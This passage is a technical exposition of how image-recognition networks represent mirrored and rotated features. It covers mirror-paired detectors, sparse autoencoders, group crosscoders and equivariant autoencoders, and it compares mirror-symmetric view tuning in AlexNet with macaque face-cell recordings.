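The illustrative weights also reproduce a property that Olah and colleagues describe as XOR-like, a preference for exactly one active input over two. Suppose two successive steps both use a = 1 and b = −0.6, with ReLU after each, and a final neuron adds the results. A left-facing head alone gives inputs of 1 and 0, which both steps leave unchanged, so the final neuron receives 1. If both detectors are active at the same place, the values fall from 1 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.4, then to 0.16 and 0.16, so the final neuron receives 0.32, less than it does for one head. With b = −1, the two inputs would cancel completely and the circuit would compute XOR exactly.

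Multiplying weights across several layers can be misleading because it ignores the ReLUs. Without them, a lone left-facing head would contribute 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the final neuron, but it actually contributes 1. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case involving boundary detectors that respond whichever side has the fine texture. When the researchers multiplied out the weights to one of these detectors from a fine-texture neuron two layers earlier, the two directions cancelled, so the fine-texture neuron appeared to have almost no influence. In fact, it can excite or inhibit the detector, depending on the image. Anyone tracing the dog-head circuit therefore has to examine each step separately, or measure how one neuron influences another for particular images.

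### Predicting the mirrored pathway

Real connections are kernels, not single numbers, and flipping the image also moves every feature to the opposite side. The kernels must therefore be flipped as well as exchanged. Writing K for a kernel and F for a left-right flip, the rule becomes

K(R → R) = F K(L → L) and K(L → R) = F K(R → L).

Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, state the same condition for a whole layer, requiring that flipping all the filters have the same effect as reordering the input and output neurons. When one pair of detectors feeds another through 5×5 kernels, this condition reduces the number of independent weights from 100 to 50. The sum and difference still separate if one mirrors the right-facing detector's activation map before adding it to the left-facing detector's map or subtracting it. But the factors 0.4 and 1.6 no longer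 describe the whole block, because the kernels can scale different spatial patterns by different amounts.

An analyst can use the rule to make a prediction. After matching the neurons into pairs, she interprets the left-facing pathway, flips its kernels, exchanges left and right in the labels, and compares the result with the weights of the right-facing pathway. Suppose the middle row of the kernel from the left-facing head detector to the left-facing head-with-neck detector is 0.8, 0.2, 0. The prediction for the right-facing pathway is 0, 0.2, 0.8. If the actual row is 0, 0.2, 0.5, the deviation is −0.3 at the right-hand position, and she can concentrate on that weight. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

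In an idealised dog-head circuit with one pair in each of three layers and one final neuron, a researcher has to interpret only five of the 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 kernels. This saving is smaller than the factor of ten for the curve detectors, but the predicted symmetry also lets her check her work. If she has described a neuron as detecting a head to the left of a neck and its partner shows no preference for the right, either the description or the pairing may be wrong.

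Before the comparison, the analyst should confirm each pairing by flipping photographs, much as the researchers rotated them for the curve detectors. She also has to allow for the rescaling symmetry of ReLU, which means that the incoming weights of mirrored neurons can differ by a positive factor. Bökman and Kahl mention that such scaled matches are possible but did not search for them. If the predicted kernel is 0, 0.2, 0.8, a kernel of 0, 0.1, 0.4 might be a perfect match because doubling it gives the prediction, but no single factor turns 0, 0.2, 0.5 into the predicted kernel.

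### Explaining the deviations

Bias in the data could cause a genuine asymmetry. Lin and colleagues trained a network to tell original photographs from mirrored ones, using 700,000 pictures of people from Instagram. The network reached 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, partly by detecting traces of image compression near the borders. It still reached 80 per cent when the researchers used random crops to suppress these traces. The remaining cues included text, which side of a shirt has the buttons, and how people hold guitars. A network trained on pictures without text reached 74 per cent. On a second photo collection, however, the network trained on random crops reached only 59 per cent, so the strength of the bias depends heavily on the source of the pictures.

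Pictures of dogs may be less biased than pictures of clothes and guitars. The human-animal pair is more likely to be affected by a bias, for example if people mostly hold a lead in the same hand. A simple first check would be to count the left-facing and right-facing cases in the training set. A stronger check is to mirror every training image and train several new networks from different random starting weights. If the data caused the deviation, it should consistently move to the other member of the pair. If the original training already included random flips, bias in the data is a much less plausible explanation, because the flips balance the two directions.

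A neuron may also have a second role that its partner lacks. *Zoom In* describes a car detector in layer mixed4c that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than reserving a neuron for cars. The researchers call this superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. If the right-facing member of a dog pair carried part of the car feature and the left-facing member did not, their weights would differ for reasons unrelated to dogs. The extra weights should then come from wheel and window detectors, and some photographs of cars should excite one neuron more than the other. Setting those weights to zero should impair the recognition of cars but leave the detection of right-facing dogs largely unaffected.

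Some asymmetries come from how the network processes the image. Bökman and Kahl point out that layers that reduce resolution often start at the left edge and, when the image's width is even, stop short of the right edge. Flipping such an image changes which pixels the layer skips. Training the network on images with an odd width would test this explanation. A detector may also lack a mirrored partner because the network doesn't need one. If a feature occurs in both orientations in every image, the network can recognise it with a detector for one orientation and still give the same answer for an image and its flip.

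When these explanations fail, the remaining one is training noise, which can also be tested. If the deviation is noise, its size and direction should vary when the network is retrained from new starting weights, and replacing the actual kernel with the predicted one should barely change the network's behaviour. A deviation's small size is not enough to show that it is noise. Voss and colleagues found a long tail of small weights besides the large ones they usually examined, and they could not say how much of the computation depends on it.

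## Finding transformed features by dictionary learning

Searching for families neuron by neuron, as the researchers did in InceptionV1, works only if each family member has its own neuron. When features are in superposition, like the car feature spread over dog detectors, a family can exist even if no neuron is a copy of another.

Suppose a curve that bulges left activates three neurons in the pattern (1, 1, 0), and the same curve rotated by 180 degrees activates them in the pattern (1, 0, 1). Neuron 1 responds to both curves, neuron 2 to the first curve and to fur, and neuron 3 to the second curve and to wheels. No two of these neurons look like rotated copies of each other, but the two patterns are a rotated pair because rotating the image by 180 degrees swaps them.

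### From neurons to directions

A sparse autoencoder looks for such patterns directly. It is a small additional network that learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and approximates each activation vector x of the original network as

x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector and fᵢ(x), which is never negative, is the strength of feature i. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the strengths, so that only a few features are active at once.

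Without the sparsity penalty, the dictionary would be arbitrary. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for a linear autoencoder with perpendicular directions: rotating the directions among themselves leaves every reconstruction unchanged. An activation of (1, 0) along two such directions becomes about (0.71, 0.71) if they turn by 45 degrees, and both descriptions reconstruct it exactly. The strengths add up to 1 in the first description and 1.41 in the second, so a penalty on their sum favours the first. The autoencoder therefore has its own parameter symmetry, which the sparsity penalty breaks.

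Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the five early layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. For mixed3b, the layer with the curve detectors, she used eight dictionary entries per neuron and trained on 5 billion activations. She sampled these from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favoring positions with large activations. She then tested the features on drawn curves, as Cammarata's group had tested the neurons. Some features closely matched the known detectors, while others peaked at orientations that no neuron covered, filling several gaps in the family. The paper plots a selection of the new detectors but gives no total.

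Gorton also decomposed neuron 359, one of the double curve detectors. It contributed mainly to three features. Two each responded to a single curve, and the third still responded to both. She suspected that the third feature was a failure of the method, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger, which supports her suspicion.

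To save computing time, she had trained only on the mixed3b neurons with 5×5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated. A later dictionary for the whole layer contained no feature confined to those neurons, and even the most specialised feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. The curve features she reported are still valid, but the restricted search will have missed features that spread across neurons with different filter sizes.

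The number of curve features in a dictionary may depend as much on the dictionary as on the network. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders with 4, 8 or 24 entries on points from a circle. The entries spread out round the circle, and with more entries, each covered a shorter arc. When the points' distance from the centre also varied, as it would if a feature could be strong or weak, extra entries stopped helping at about two per dimension. In a dictionary of 7,680 entries for mixed3b, a meaningful fraction had a near-duplicate, but the researchers could not tell whether these entries covered a continuous family more finely or merely duplicated each other.

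*Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes a similar effect with 1,600 artificial circles in a space of 200 dimensions. Doubling the dictionary size roughly doubled the number of directions per circle, although four would have been enough. A new curve feature that fills a gap in orientation is therefore better evidence than a count of features, because it shows that mixed3b carries information about that orientation. Gorton's tests on images do not show whether later layers use the new direction.

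### Group crosscoders

An ordinary sparse autoencoder produces an unsorted list of features, and someone still has to find the families in it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem for features that recur in several layers of a language model. Grouping these features after training can be difficult, partly because training is random. A crosscoder groups them during training by learning one dictionary for all the layers together.

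Gorton adapted this idea in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, replacing the different layers with transformed versions of the same image. Her group contains 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, and the same 16 combined with a flip, which makes 32 transformations. The encoder receives only the activation for the original image I, written x₀ = a(I), and computes the feature strengths

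f(x₀) = ReLU(Wₑx₀ + bₑ).

From these strengths, the decoder predicts the activations for all 32 versions, joined into one long vector x = [a(gI) for every g in the group]:

x̂ = W_d f(x₀) + b_d.

The loss, averaged over the training examples, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x₀) ‖dᵢ‖,

where dᵢ is the column of W_d that belongs to feature i, and λ = 3 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying each strength by the length of its column stops the crosscoder from evading the penalty with tiny strengths and long columns. Mixed3b has 480 neurons, so the encoder reads 480 numbers and the decoder predicts 32 × 480 = 15,360. Each activation comes from a single point in the image. Gorton turns the activation grid back after each transformation so that she reads the same part of the picture every time, and she excludes points outside a circle to avoid effects at the edges.

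A feature's dictionary vector therefore has 32 blocks. For an upward-opening curve, for example, the first block is the direction for upward-opening curves, and the block for a quarter turn is the direction for sideways-opening curves. The vector for a sideways-opening curve contains the same blocks but starts with a different one.

Transforming a feature therefore corresponds to reordering its blocks. If feature j detects feature i's pattern after a transformation g, then block h of feature j should equal block hg of feature i, where hg means g followed by h. A one-step rotation shifts the blocks one place around the circle within each half of the vector. A flip swaps the two halves and reverses the order of the rotations in both. Gorton's written formula reverses only one half, so applying it twice does not restore the original vector, although two flips should. If her code uses the same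 formula, mirrored features may score too low, but rotated ones will still match.

The similarity of two features is the best match over all the reorderings:

Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g fⱼ).

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are the dictionary vectors, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a simplified case with four quarter turns and four curve neurons A, B, C and D, the upward curve has the blocks A, B, C, D and the next curve has B, C, D, A. Their blocks don't match in any position, so their cosine is 0. Shifting one of them by a single place makes them identical, so S = 1.

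Comparing the blocks within one vector shows which transformations leave the feature unchanged. A curve's blocks repeat only after 16 steps of 22.5 degrees, or a full turn. In the simplified case, a line has the blocks H, V, H, V, for horizontal and vertical, which repeat after half a turn. Gorton shows the similarities between blocks in a table. For a curve, the part of the table that covers rotations has one bright diagonal. For line feature 295, it has two more stripes, eight steps from the diagonal, because a line looks the same after eight steps, or 180 degrees.

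### How strong the evidence is

Gorton used UMAP, which places similar points close together, to map the features by their similarities, first in four dimensions and then in two. The map's clusters largely matched the families from 2020. One cluster, for divots and corners, ranged from rounded shapes to angular ones. A map of ordinary sparse autoencoder features also had structure within families such as the curves, but the boundaries between families were less clear.

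This comparison favours the crosscoder because it uses different similarity measures for the two sets of features. Gorton compared the ordinary features by plain cosine, which counts rotated copies of a curve detector as different, whereas S counts them as the same. A fair test would use the same measure for both. Her appendix describes a way to do this, which is to record an ordinary feature's strength on all the transformed images and reorder those records, but she reports no results from it.

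The evidence also comes from only one layer and one training run of a single pass over the data, and the paper shows the block patterns of only three features. UMAP can exaggerate the separation between groups, so the clusters need a numerical comparison with the 2020 labels, preferably over several runs. The crosscoder sorts features into plausible families, but Gorton reports no experiment that removes a feature or edits its blocks to see what happens later in the network, so the paper does not show that InceptionV1 uses them as families.

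### One matrix for a rotation

A crosscoder's dictionary grows with the group, because every transformation adds a block. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a single matrix M instead. Let ψ(x) be the activation for an image x in a standard orientation, and let g be a quarter turn. They fit M by minimising the average of

‖ψ(gᵖx) − Mᵖψ(x)‖²

over images and over p = 1, 2, 3, 4, so that applying M p times should have the same effect as turning the image p times. M starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing and is already correct if the activations are invariant. If a rotation only swaps neurons, M can learn the swap, and if the effect is spread over the whole layer, M can mix all the neurons. In this way the method adapts to however much equivariance the network has.

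They separately train a sparse autoencoder to map the activations for all four rotations to the activation for the standard orientation. Its features don't depend on rotation, so a shape needs one feature instead of four. M then maps the reconstruction back to the actual image's orientation.

The networks were two small image autoencoders, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained to compress and restore synthetic pictures with one of eight shapes in each quadrant. M accounted for 98.7 per cent of the variance in the rotated activations. Predicting that rotation would leave the activations unchanged accounted for only 5 per cent in the convolutional network and 49 per cent in the fully connected one.

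To test whether the features were useful, Erdogan and Lucic posed 180 yes-or-no questions about the pictures. For each question, they kept the few features that differed most between the two answers, rebuilt the activations from those features alone, and trained a classifier on the result. A later version of the paper adds a vision transformer as a third base network. The table gives its average F1 scores (1 is perfect) for quarter turns, with four active features per image and four features kept.

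| Question | Ordinary autoencoder | Wide autoencoder | Equivariant autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shape present? | 0.667 | 0.627 | 0.745 |
| Is it present in a given orientation? | 0.563 | 0.464 | 0.760 |
| Is it present in a given quadrant? | 0.274 | 0.222 | 0.405 |
| Is it present in a given orientation and quadrant? | 0.343 | 0.275 | 0.509 |

The wide autoencoder has more features so that it can learn a separate one for each orientation. The best equivariant autoencoder scored higher than the wide one in 79 of 80 comparisons, which varied the sparsity, the number of features kept and the group. The exception was a question about quadrants in images that could also be flipped, where the wide autoencoder scored 0.639 and the equivariant one scored 0.599.

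Some of this advantage may come from information outside the activations. The equivariant features do not encode rotation, so the reconstruction needs the value of p to restore the right orientation. If the experimenters supplied p, the classifier received information about orientation and position that an ordinary autoencoder had to extract from the activations. Knowing p does not help with the first question, since rotating a picture does not add or remove a shape. The gain on that question, from 0.667 to 0.745, is therefore the most reliable evidence that the features are better.

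The equivariant autoencoders reconstructed the activations less well than ordinary ones of similar sparsity. The later version examines this trade-off on artificial activations built from known features, which come in families of 8, 16 or 32 transformed copies. Erdogan and Lucic score recovery by pairing each true feature with a learned direction and averaging the cosine similarities. The equivariant autoencoders reconstructed these activations less well than the alternatives, including a group crosscoder, but recovered the features better. In another run, with families of four and randomly chosen standard orientations, average recovery ranged from 0.73 to 0.88, depending on the version and dictionary size.

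One dictionary can reconstruct activations worse than another and still recover the true features better, because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations and only some of them contain the true directions. Researchers can measure recovery only when they know the true features, as they do with artificial data, so they have to judge a dictionary for InceptionV1 by other means.

### Finding symmetry or building it in

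Dictionary methods differ in how much symmetry they assume. *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning* (2020) requires every entry to be a transformed copy of one of a few basic entries, so families appear in the result by design. At the other end, *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (2026) learns the transformation from data, in one case from the responses of 110 neurons in mouse visual cortex to striped patterns at six orientations. Group crosscoders and equivariant autoencoders fall in between. The user chooses the group, so neither can reveal a symmetry the user did not include, but the blocks and the matrix M can take any values.

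That freedom is less of a safeguard than it seems. A crosscoder's target for an image I is the list of activations a(hI) for all transformations h. In any network, the list for the rotated image gI, a(hgI), has the same entries in a different order. Suppose a network with one neuron gives the arbitrary responses 7, 2, 9 and 4 to a curve at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The list is (7, 2, 9, 4) for the curve at 0 degrees and (2, 9, 4, 7) for the curve at 90 degrees. Shifting one list by one place makes them identical, although the network has learned nothing about rotation.

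Whether the encoder can use the activation for the original image to distinguish the curves does depend on the network. The one-neuron network offers little basis for four separate features, and mixed3b evidently offers more. Distinct features for many orientations therefore show that the layer distinguishes those orientations, but a high S between them adds little. The stripes for line feature 295 also tell us little, because a straight line rotated by 180 degrees is the same image and any network must respond to it in the same way. The block pattern is more informative when the images differ but the activations agree, as with boundary detectors that respond regardless of which side has the fine texture.

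The good fit of M has a similar weakness. In the convolutional network, the measured activations are close to a sum of four contributions, one from each quadrant, because the last step before them is linear and the earlier filters are small. Eight shapes in their possible orientations and quadrants give 112 different contributions, fewer than the 256 entries in the activation vector, so the contributions can be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. If they are, some matrix will map each to its rotated counterpart, whatever the network has learned. Both base networks were also trained on randomly rotated pictures, so the result is little evidence about symmetry that arises without such training.

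To settle whether the symmetry is learned, one would run the same crosscoder, or fit the same matrix, on a copy of the network with random weights. If the clusters, the block patterns and the fit were as good there, they would reflect the images and the method. Only the difference between the trained and untrained copies would count as learned symmetry.

The method can also be checked on networks where the correct result is known. *Structure is in the zoom* (2026) tests a different probe this way, on a digit classifier that is exactly equivariant to quarter turns. Averaging the classifier's activations over the four rotations removes all information about rotation, so a sound probe should detect none afterwards. The probe's rotation scores in the three layers were 0.014, 0.093 and 0.096 before averaging, and 0.000, 0.000 and −0.009 after it. Its score for digit identity in the last layer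 was still positive after averaging, at 0.047, so the probe had not stopped working. A group crosscoder should likewise find complete families before averaging and only invariant features after it.

Neither control shows whether the network uses a family. Testing that requires an intervention. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, carried one out on an image-classification network designed to be equivariant to quarter turns. The network's final layer gives four vectors, one per orientation, and the classifier has separate weights for each. They replaced these weights with their average, so the classifier could use only the sum of the four vectors. Accuracy fell by 9.19 percentage points in networks trained from scratch and by 4.90 points in networks pre-trained on ImageNet, so the classifier had been using the differences between orientations. The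 same edit could be made to the weights from a family of curve features to the next layer.

Removing single features is a simpler test, but it needs a baseline. *The Objective Decides* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a network that models a pendulum and looked for a feature that tracked a conserved quantity. Removing the best match disturbed the network's prediction of that quantity seven times as much as removing a random feature. The disturbance was still small because the information was spread over about 58 active features. A rotated family could be redundant in the same way, so removing one curve feature might have little effect even if the network relies on the whole family.

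## Units that respond equally to left and right views of a face

A detector for left profiles and a detector for right profiles form a mirror pair. In the later layers of many image classifiers, single units respond equally to both profiles but differently to the views in between. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) traced this pattern to the objects a network learns to recognise and to the point where it discards information about position. They propose the same explanation for macaque brain cells that respond this way.

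### Three kinds of view tuning

The macaque's temporal lobe has six patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces. Freiwald and Tsao (2010), in *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, recorded from single cells in four of them while two monkeys looked at pictures of 25 people, each from eight directions. In the middle patches, ML and MF, cells that preferred profiles responded to only the left or only the right one. Further forward, in the patch AL, 92 of 215 cells responded at least twice as strongly to one of the profiles as to a frontal face. On average, these cells responded 92 per cent as strongly to the other profile as to the preferred one. When the monkeys saw heads at random orientations, 43 of 57 AL cells had two separate response peaks at mirrored orientations. In AM, the patch furthest forward, cells' responses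 depended much less on the view and more on the person's identity.

The table gives made-up responses for one unit of each kind.

| Unit | −90° (left profile) | −45° | 0° (frontal) | 45° | 90° (right profile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View-specific | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirror-tuned | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| View-invariant | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Adding the view-specific row to its mirror image (0, 0, 1, 4, 10) gives the mirror-tuned row. Adding a second mirror-tuned unit that prefers frontal faces (0, 6, 8, 6, 0) then gives the view-invariant row. Freiwald and Tsao proposed a similar sequence, in which cells first pool mirrored views of a person and later cells pool all views. The response times are consistent with this order, averaging 88 milliseconds in ML and MF, 104 in AL and 124 in AM.

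Because a face is nearly symmetric, a mirror-tuned unit is also roughly invariant to flipping the image, like the InceptionV1 neurons that merge the two dog-head pathways. It is not invariant to turning the head.

### Measuring mirror tuning in a network

Farzmahdi's group rendered 25 objects in each of nine categories from nine directions, 22.5 degrees apart, which gave 2,025 greyscale images. They equalised the brightness and contrast of the images so that neither could produce the effect. Their main network was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, the first of which is called fc6.

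They first standardised each unit's activations, which removes the arbitrary scale of a ReLU unit. Then, for each object and layer, they measured the difference between the activations for every pair of views as one minus their correlation across units. This gives a 9 × 9 table D. Reversing the order of its columns swaps each view with its mirror image. The index of mirror tuning is the correlation between D and the reversed table, leaving out the frontal view.

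In a perfectly mirror-tuned layer, the left and right profiles produce the same activations, so they are equally far from any third view. Reversing the columns therefore changes nothing, and the index is 1. In a view-specific layer, activations usually differ more as the angle between views grows. With views at −90, −45, 45 and 90 degrees and differences proportional to that angle, the index is about −0.8. In a view-invariant layer, the differences are small and mostly noise, so the index is near zero.

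For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, AlexNet's index was below 0.1 or negative in every convolutional layer and above 0.6 from fc6 onwards. Cars and boats had a high index from the first layer. Their fronts and backs look roughly alike, so a side view hardly changes when flipped. Fruits and flowers had a low index in every layer. They look similar from all sides, so there is little view tuning to mirror. An untrained AlexNet showed no jump at fc6.

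Six other convolutional networks gave similar results, with the index always highest in a fully connected layer or a layer that averages over positions. A vision transformer did not show the pattern.

### From symmetric objects to mirror-tuned units

A training photograph of a horse or a dog's head keeps its label when mirrored, so the network benefits from treating a feature and its mirror image alike.

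Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a map of its activations across the image. Farzmahdi and colleagues measured a form of equivariance in which flipping the image flips each filter's map without exchanging maps between filters. Under this condition, a filter that responds to noses pointing left must also respond to noses pointing right. The condition for mirror pairs also allows a flip to exchange two filters, so a perfect pair of left-facing and right-facing detectors would meet it but fail this stricter condition.

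Suppose such a filter responds to noses in profile, and its map has only four positions in a row. A nose pointing left gives the map (0, 5, 0, 0), and flipping the image gives (0, 0, 5, 0). A view-specific unit could still tell these apart by position, but a unit that adds up the map receives 5 in both cases. If f gives the maps, g is the flip and h is the pooling step that ignores position, then

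h(f(gx)) = h(g f(x)) = h(f(x)).

The first equality follows from equivariance, and the second holds because the pooled unit ignores position. A frontal face barely activates the nose-profile filter, so the pooled unit can still distinguish profile from frontal views.

A fully connected unit has a separate weight for each position, but it can respond equally to mirrored maps without ignoring position if its weights are symmetric about the vertical midline. Weights of 1, 2, 2, 1 give 10 for both maps above, whereas weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 give 10 and 15. The weights of fc6 were highly symmetric in this sense. Replacing fc6 with a plain average over positions produced almost the same index, so the effect comes from the maps that fc6 receives rather than from its learned weights.

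Several experiments test parts of this account. In the trained AlexNet, equivariance to left-right flips increased through the convolutional layers. It was weaker for up-down flips and weakest for quarter turns. The architecture treats these transformations alike, so the differences must come from training or from the test images. In an untrained copy, the gap between left-right and up-down flips was smaller, which suggests that training contributes to it. The gap between up-down flips and quarter turns remained, which suggests that it comes from the test images.

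To find out which parts of an image mattered to a mirror-tuned unit, the researchers greyed out 5,000 random combinations of pixels in each image and recorded the unit's response. Keeping only the most influential quarter of the object's pixels largely preserved the tuning, and greying out those pixels destroyed it. Moving the retained patches to random places had little effect. These results are expected if the unit sums local features with little regard to position, but not if it recognises the overall shape of a head in profile.

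### Changing the labels

The researchers also trained four small networks of the same design on different images. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, without added flipped copies. It developed considerable mirror tuning for faces, although CIFAR-10 has no category for human faces. A second network learned to read digits, most of which are asymmetric, in photographs of house numbers. It developed very little mirror tuning for faces.

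These two data sets differ in many ways, so the other two networks provide the better comparison. Both were trained on the house numbers with half the images flipped. For one network, a mirrored 7 was still labeled a 7, and mirror tuning for faces appeared. For the other, the mirrored digits were labeled as ten additional classes, and the tuning stayed low.

Both networks saw the same images, so the labels must have made the difference. The result also shows that mirror tuning doesn't require bilaterally symmetric objects. A 7 is not symmetric, but the network developed mirror tuning when the task required the same answer for a 7 and its mirror image. When objects are symmetric, the task includes this requirement even if nobody flips the images. Farzmahdi and colleagues conclude that the requirement is sufficient when the network also pools over positions. However, they trained only one network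 on each set of images and labels, and measured equivariance only in AlexNet. Repeating the experiment from several random starts, and measuring the equivariance of the convolutional layers each time, would test the middle step directly.

### Comparison with the macaque recordings

To compare AlexNet with monkeys, the researchers used Freiwald and Tsao's recordings of monkey cells responding to pictures of 25 people, each seen from five directions. They computed how much the responses to every pair of pictures differed, both in the cells and in each layer of AlexNet, and correlated the cells' differences with each layer's. ML and MF matched the last convolutional layers best, AL matched fc6, and AM matched the fully connected layers.

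They then split each layer's activations into two parts, one from the sum of the responses to a picture and its mirror image and one from the difference. In a mirror pair, the same split separates a dog head's presence from its direction. The sum accounted for nearly all the agreement with AL and AM, while the difference contributed more to the agreement with ML and MF. In most convolutional layers, the difference reduced the agreement with AL and AM, so the match at fc6 depends on ignoring reflection. But the comparison shows only which pictures produce similar responses, and different mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

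The theory predicts mirror tuning for objects other than faces, outside the face patches. *Keypoint-based modeling reveals fine-grained body pose tuning in superior temporal sulcus neurons* (2025) offers some support from macaque cells that respond to bodies. In the anterior superior temporal sulcus, a model with mirror tuning predicted the responses better, on average, than a model based on two-dimensional poses. A view-dependent three-dimensional model also did better than the two-dimensional one, so the improvement is not specific to mirror tuning.

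### The earlier account by Leibo and colleagues

Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning*, had explained the AL cells by the way neurons adjust their connections. In their model, a developing neuron sees one face turn from left profile to right profile. Its weights w change by Oja's rule,

Δw = α(yx − y²w),

where x is the input, y = w · x is the neuron's response and α sets the speed of learning. The first term strengthens connections from inputs that are active together with the neuron, and the second keeps the weights from growing without limit. The weights settle on the main principal component of the inputs, the direction along which they are strongest overall. With noise or inhibition between neurons, other neurons learn further components.

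A two-pixel example shows where the symmetry comes from. Suppose the left profile is (3, 1) and the right profile is (1, 3). Multiplying each image's pixel values in pairs and adding the results over both images gives a matrix with rows (10, 6) and (6, 10). Apart from scale, its components are (1, 1), which is symmetric, and (1, −1), which is antisymmetric. A neuron with the symmetric weights gives 4 for both profiles, and one with the antisymmetric weights gives 2 for the left and −2 for the right. If each neuron then squares its total, each responds equally to the two profiles.

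The general proof is similar. Since the face is symmetric, the training views include the reflection of every view. Reflecting all the views therefore leaves their matrix C unchanged, so CR = RC, where R is the reflection. If w is a component with Cw = λw, then C(Rw) = λ(Rw), so Rw is also a component with the same λ. If no other component shares that λ, Rw must be w or −w.

Leibo and colleagues proved that many learning rules lead to approximate view invariance at the end of the model. In their simulations, the mirror tuning disappeared when they replaced principal components with independent components, which a different learning rule produces. They therefore suggested that AL learns by something like Oja's rule. The later results weaken this inference, because networks trained by ordinary error correction, with ReLU instead of squaring, also develop mirror tuning.

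Farzmahdi and colleagues treat the earlier model as a special case of their own because its units also combine inputs from the whole image. That description fits the symmetric components better than the antisymmetric ones, which need the squaring step. With ReLU instead, the component (1, −1) would give 2 for one profile and 0 for the other. The two accounts also differ when the face moves sideways, because Leibo's components are symmetric only about the centre of the image. The trained convolutional networks kept their mirror tuning across the visual field, as AL cells roughly do. Leibo's group supports its account with a proof, whereas Farzmahdi's group relies on simulations.

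### What the reviewers questioned

In the reviews *eLife* published with the paper, the third reviewer objected that training could not be the whole cause. The reviewer called the "simple learning-driven explanation" wrong because Baek and colleagues had reported in 2021 that networks with random weights also contain mirror-tuned units. Farzmahdi's group repeated the analysis and also found such units, but many units that met Baek's criterion had asymmetric tuning. With a stricter criterion, the first fully connected layer had more than twice as many mirror-tuned units after training as before. Random weights can therefore produce some mirror-tuned units, but the sharp rise in their number across the layer depends on training.

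In *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022) found view-specific and view-invariant units in the last convolutional layer of untrained AlexNets. They counted a unit as view-specific if its response had a single peak across views, and as view-invariant if its response did not vary significantly with view. Among units selective for toilets, an average of 504 were view-specific and 96 were view-invariant. A unit with two mirrored peaks fits neither definition, so these counts do not show how common mirror tuning is before training.

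The second reviewer was concerned that the original paper covered only AlexNet and a similar network, VGG. The researchers responded by adding deeper networks, the transformer, and a network by Yildirim and colleagues that reconstructs faces in three dimensions. The third reviewer pointed out that nobody had measured how symmetric the objects were. The researchers didn't have access to the three-dimensional models, so they estimated the objects' symmetry from the rendered views. The editors had criticised the first version for overlooking mirror symmetry in untrained networks, but dropped the criticism from their evaluation of the final paper.

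The first reviewer pointed out that networks trained to identify faces had shown less mirror tuning than AL, and the researchers confirmed this for one called VGGFace. They compared it with VGG16, a similar network trained on ImageNet. The average difference between views of the same face was 0.70 in VGGFace and 0.93 in VGG16, while the difference between people seen from the same direction was 0.84 in VGGFace and 0.58 in VGG16. VGGFace separates people more and views less, perhaps because it learned mainly from frontal photographs. Still, training on face identity alone gives a poorer match to the intermediate stage of the monkey's face system than training on general objects.

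The same reviewer asked whether view invariance requires mirror tuning at all, and Farzmahdi and colleagues agreed that it doesn't. A model in Leibo's paper has no mirror-tuned stage. It stores separate views of each face and sums the responses across them, and it recognised faces across views about as well as the model with principal components.

### Interpreting a unit with two preferred poses

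The images that most excite a mirror-tuned unit may be left and right profiles, with few frontal faces. The unit can look as if it responds to two unrelated features, especially as the two profiles have little in common pixel by pixel. Flipping the images is a quick first test. A flip should usually change the activation of a unit that combines two unrelated features, but a mirror-tuned unit should respond about equally to an image and its mirror image, even for objects other than faces. Turning a rendered head in small steps then shows whether the unit has two mirrored peaks or responds equally to every view.

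Whether such a unit can be split into left and right features also depends on whether the rest of the layer responds differently to the two poses. Gorton's sparse autoencoder could split a double curve detector into single-curve features because the other neurons in the layer carried enough information to distinguish the curves. If every unit in a layer responds identically to the left and right profiles, the two pictures have the same activation vector, and no dictionary can separate them. The unit should then be described as detecting "a face in profile", without a direction.

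Whether a mirror-tuned unit helps build view invariance depends on the layers after it. In the simplest case, a later unit would have positive weights from this unit and from units that prefer frontal faces. Removing the mirror-tuned unit should then weaken the later unit's response to both profiles more than to frontal views. Farzmahdi and colleagues do not report this experiment. AlexNet's index remains high after fc6, so it is not clear that the network completes the sequence that Freiwald and Tsao proposed for the monkey.

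## Mirrored filters in networks trained on flipped images

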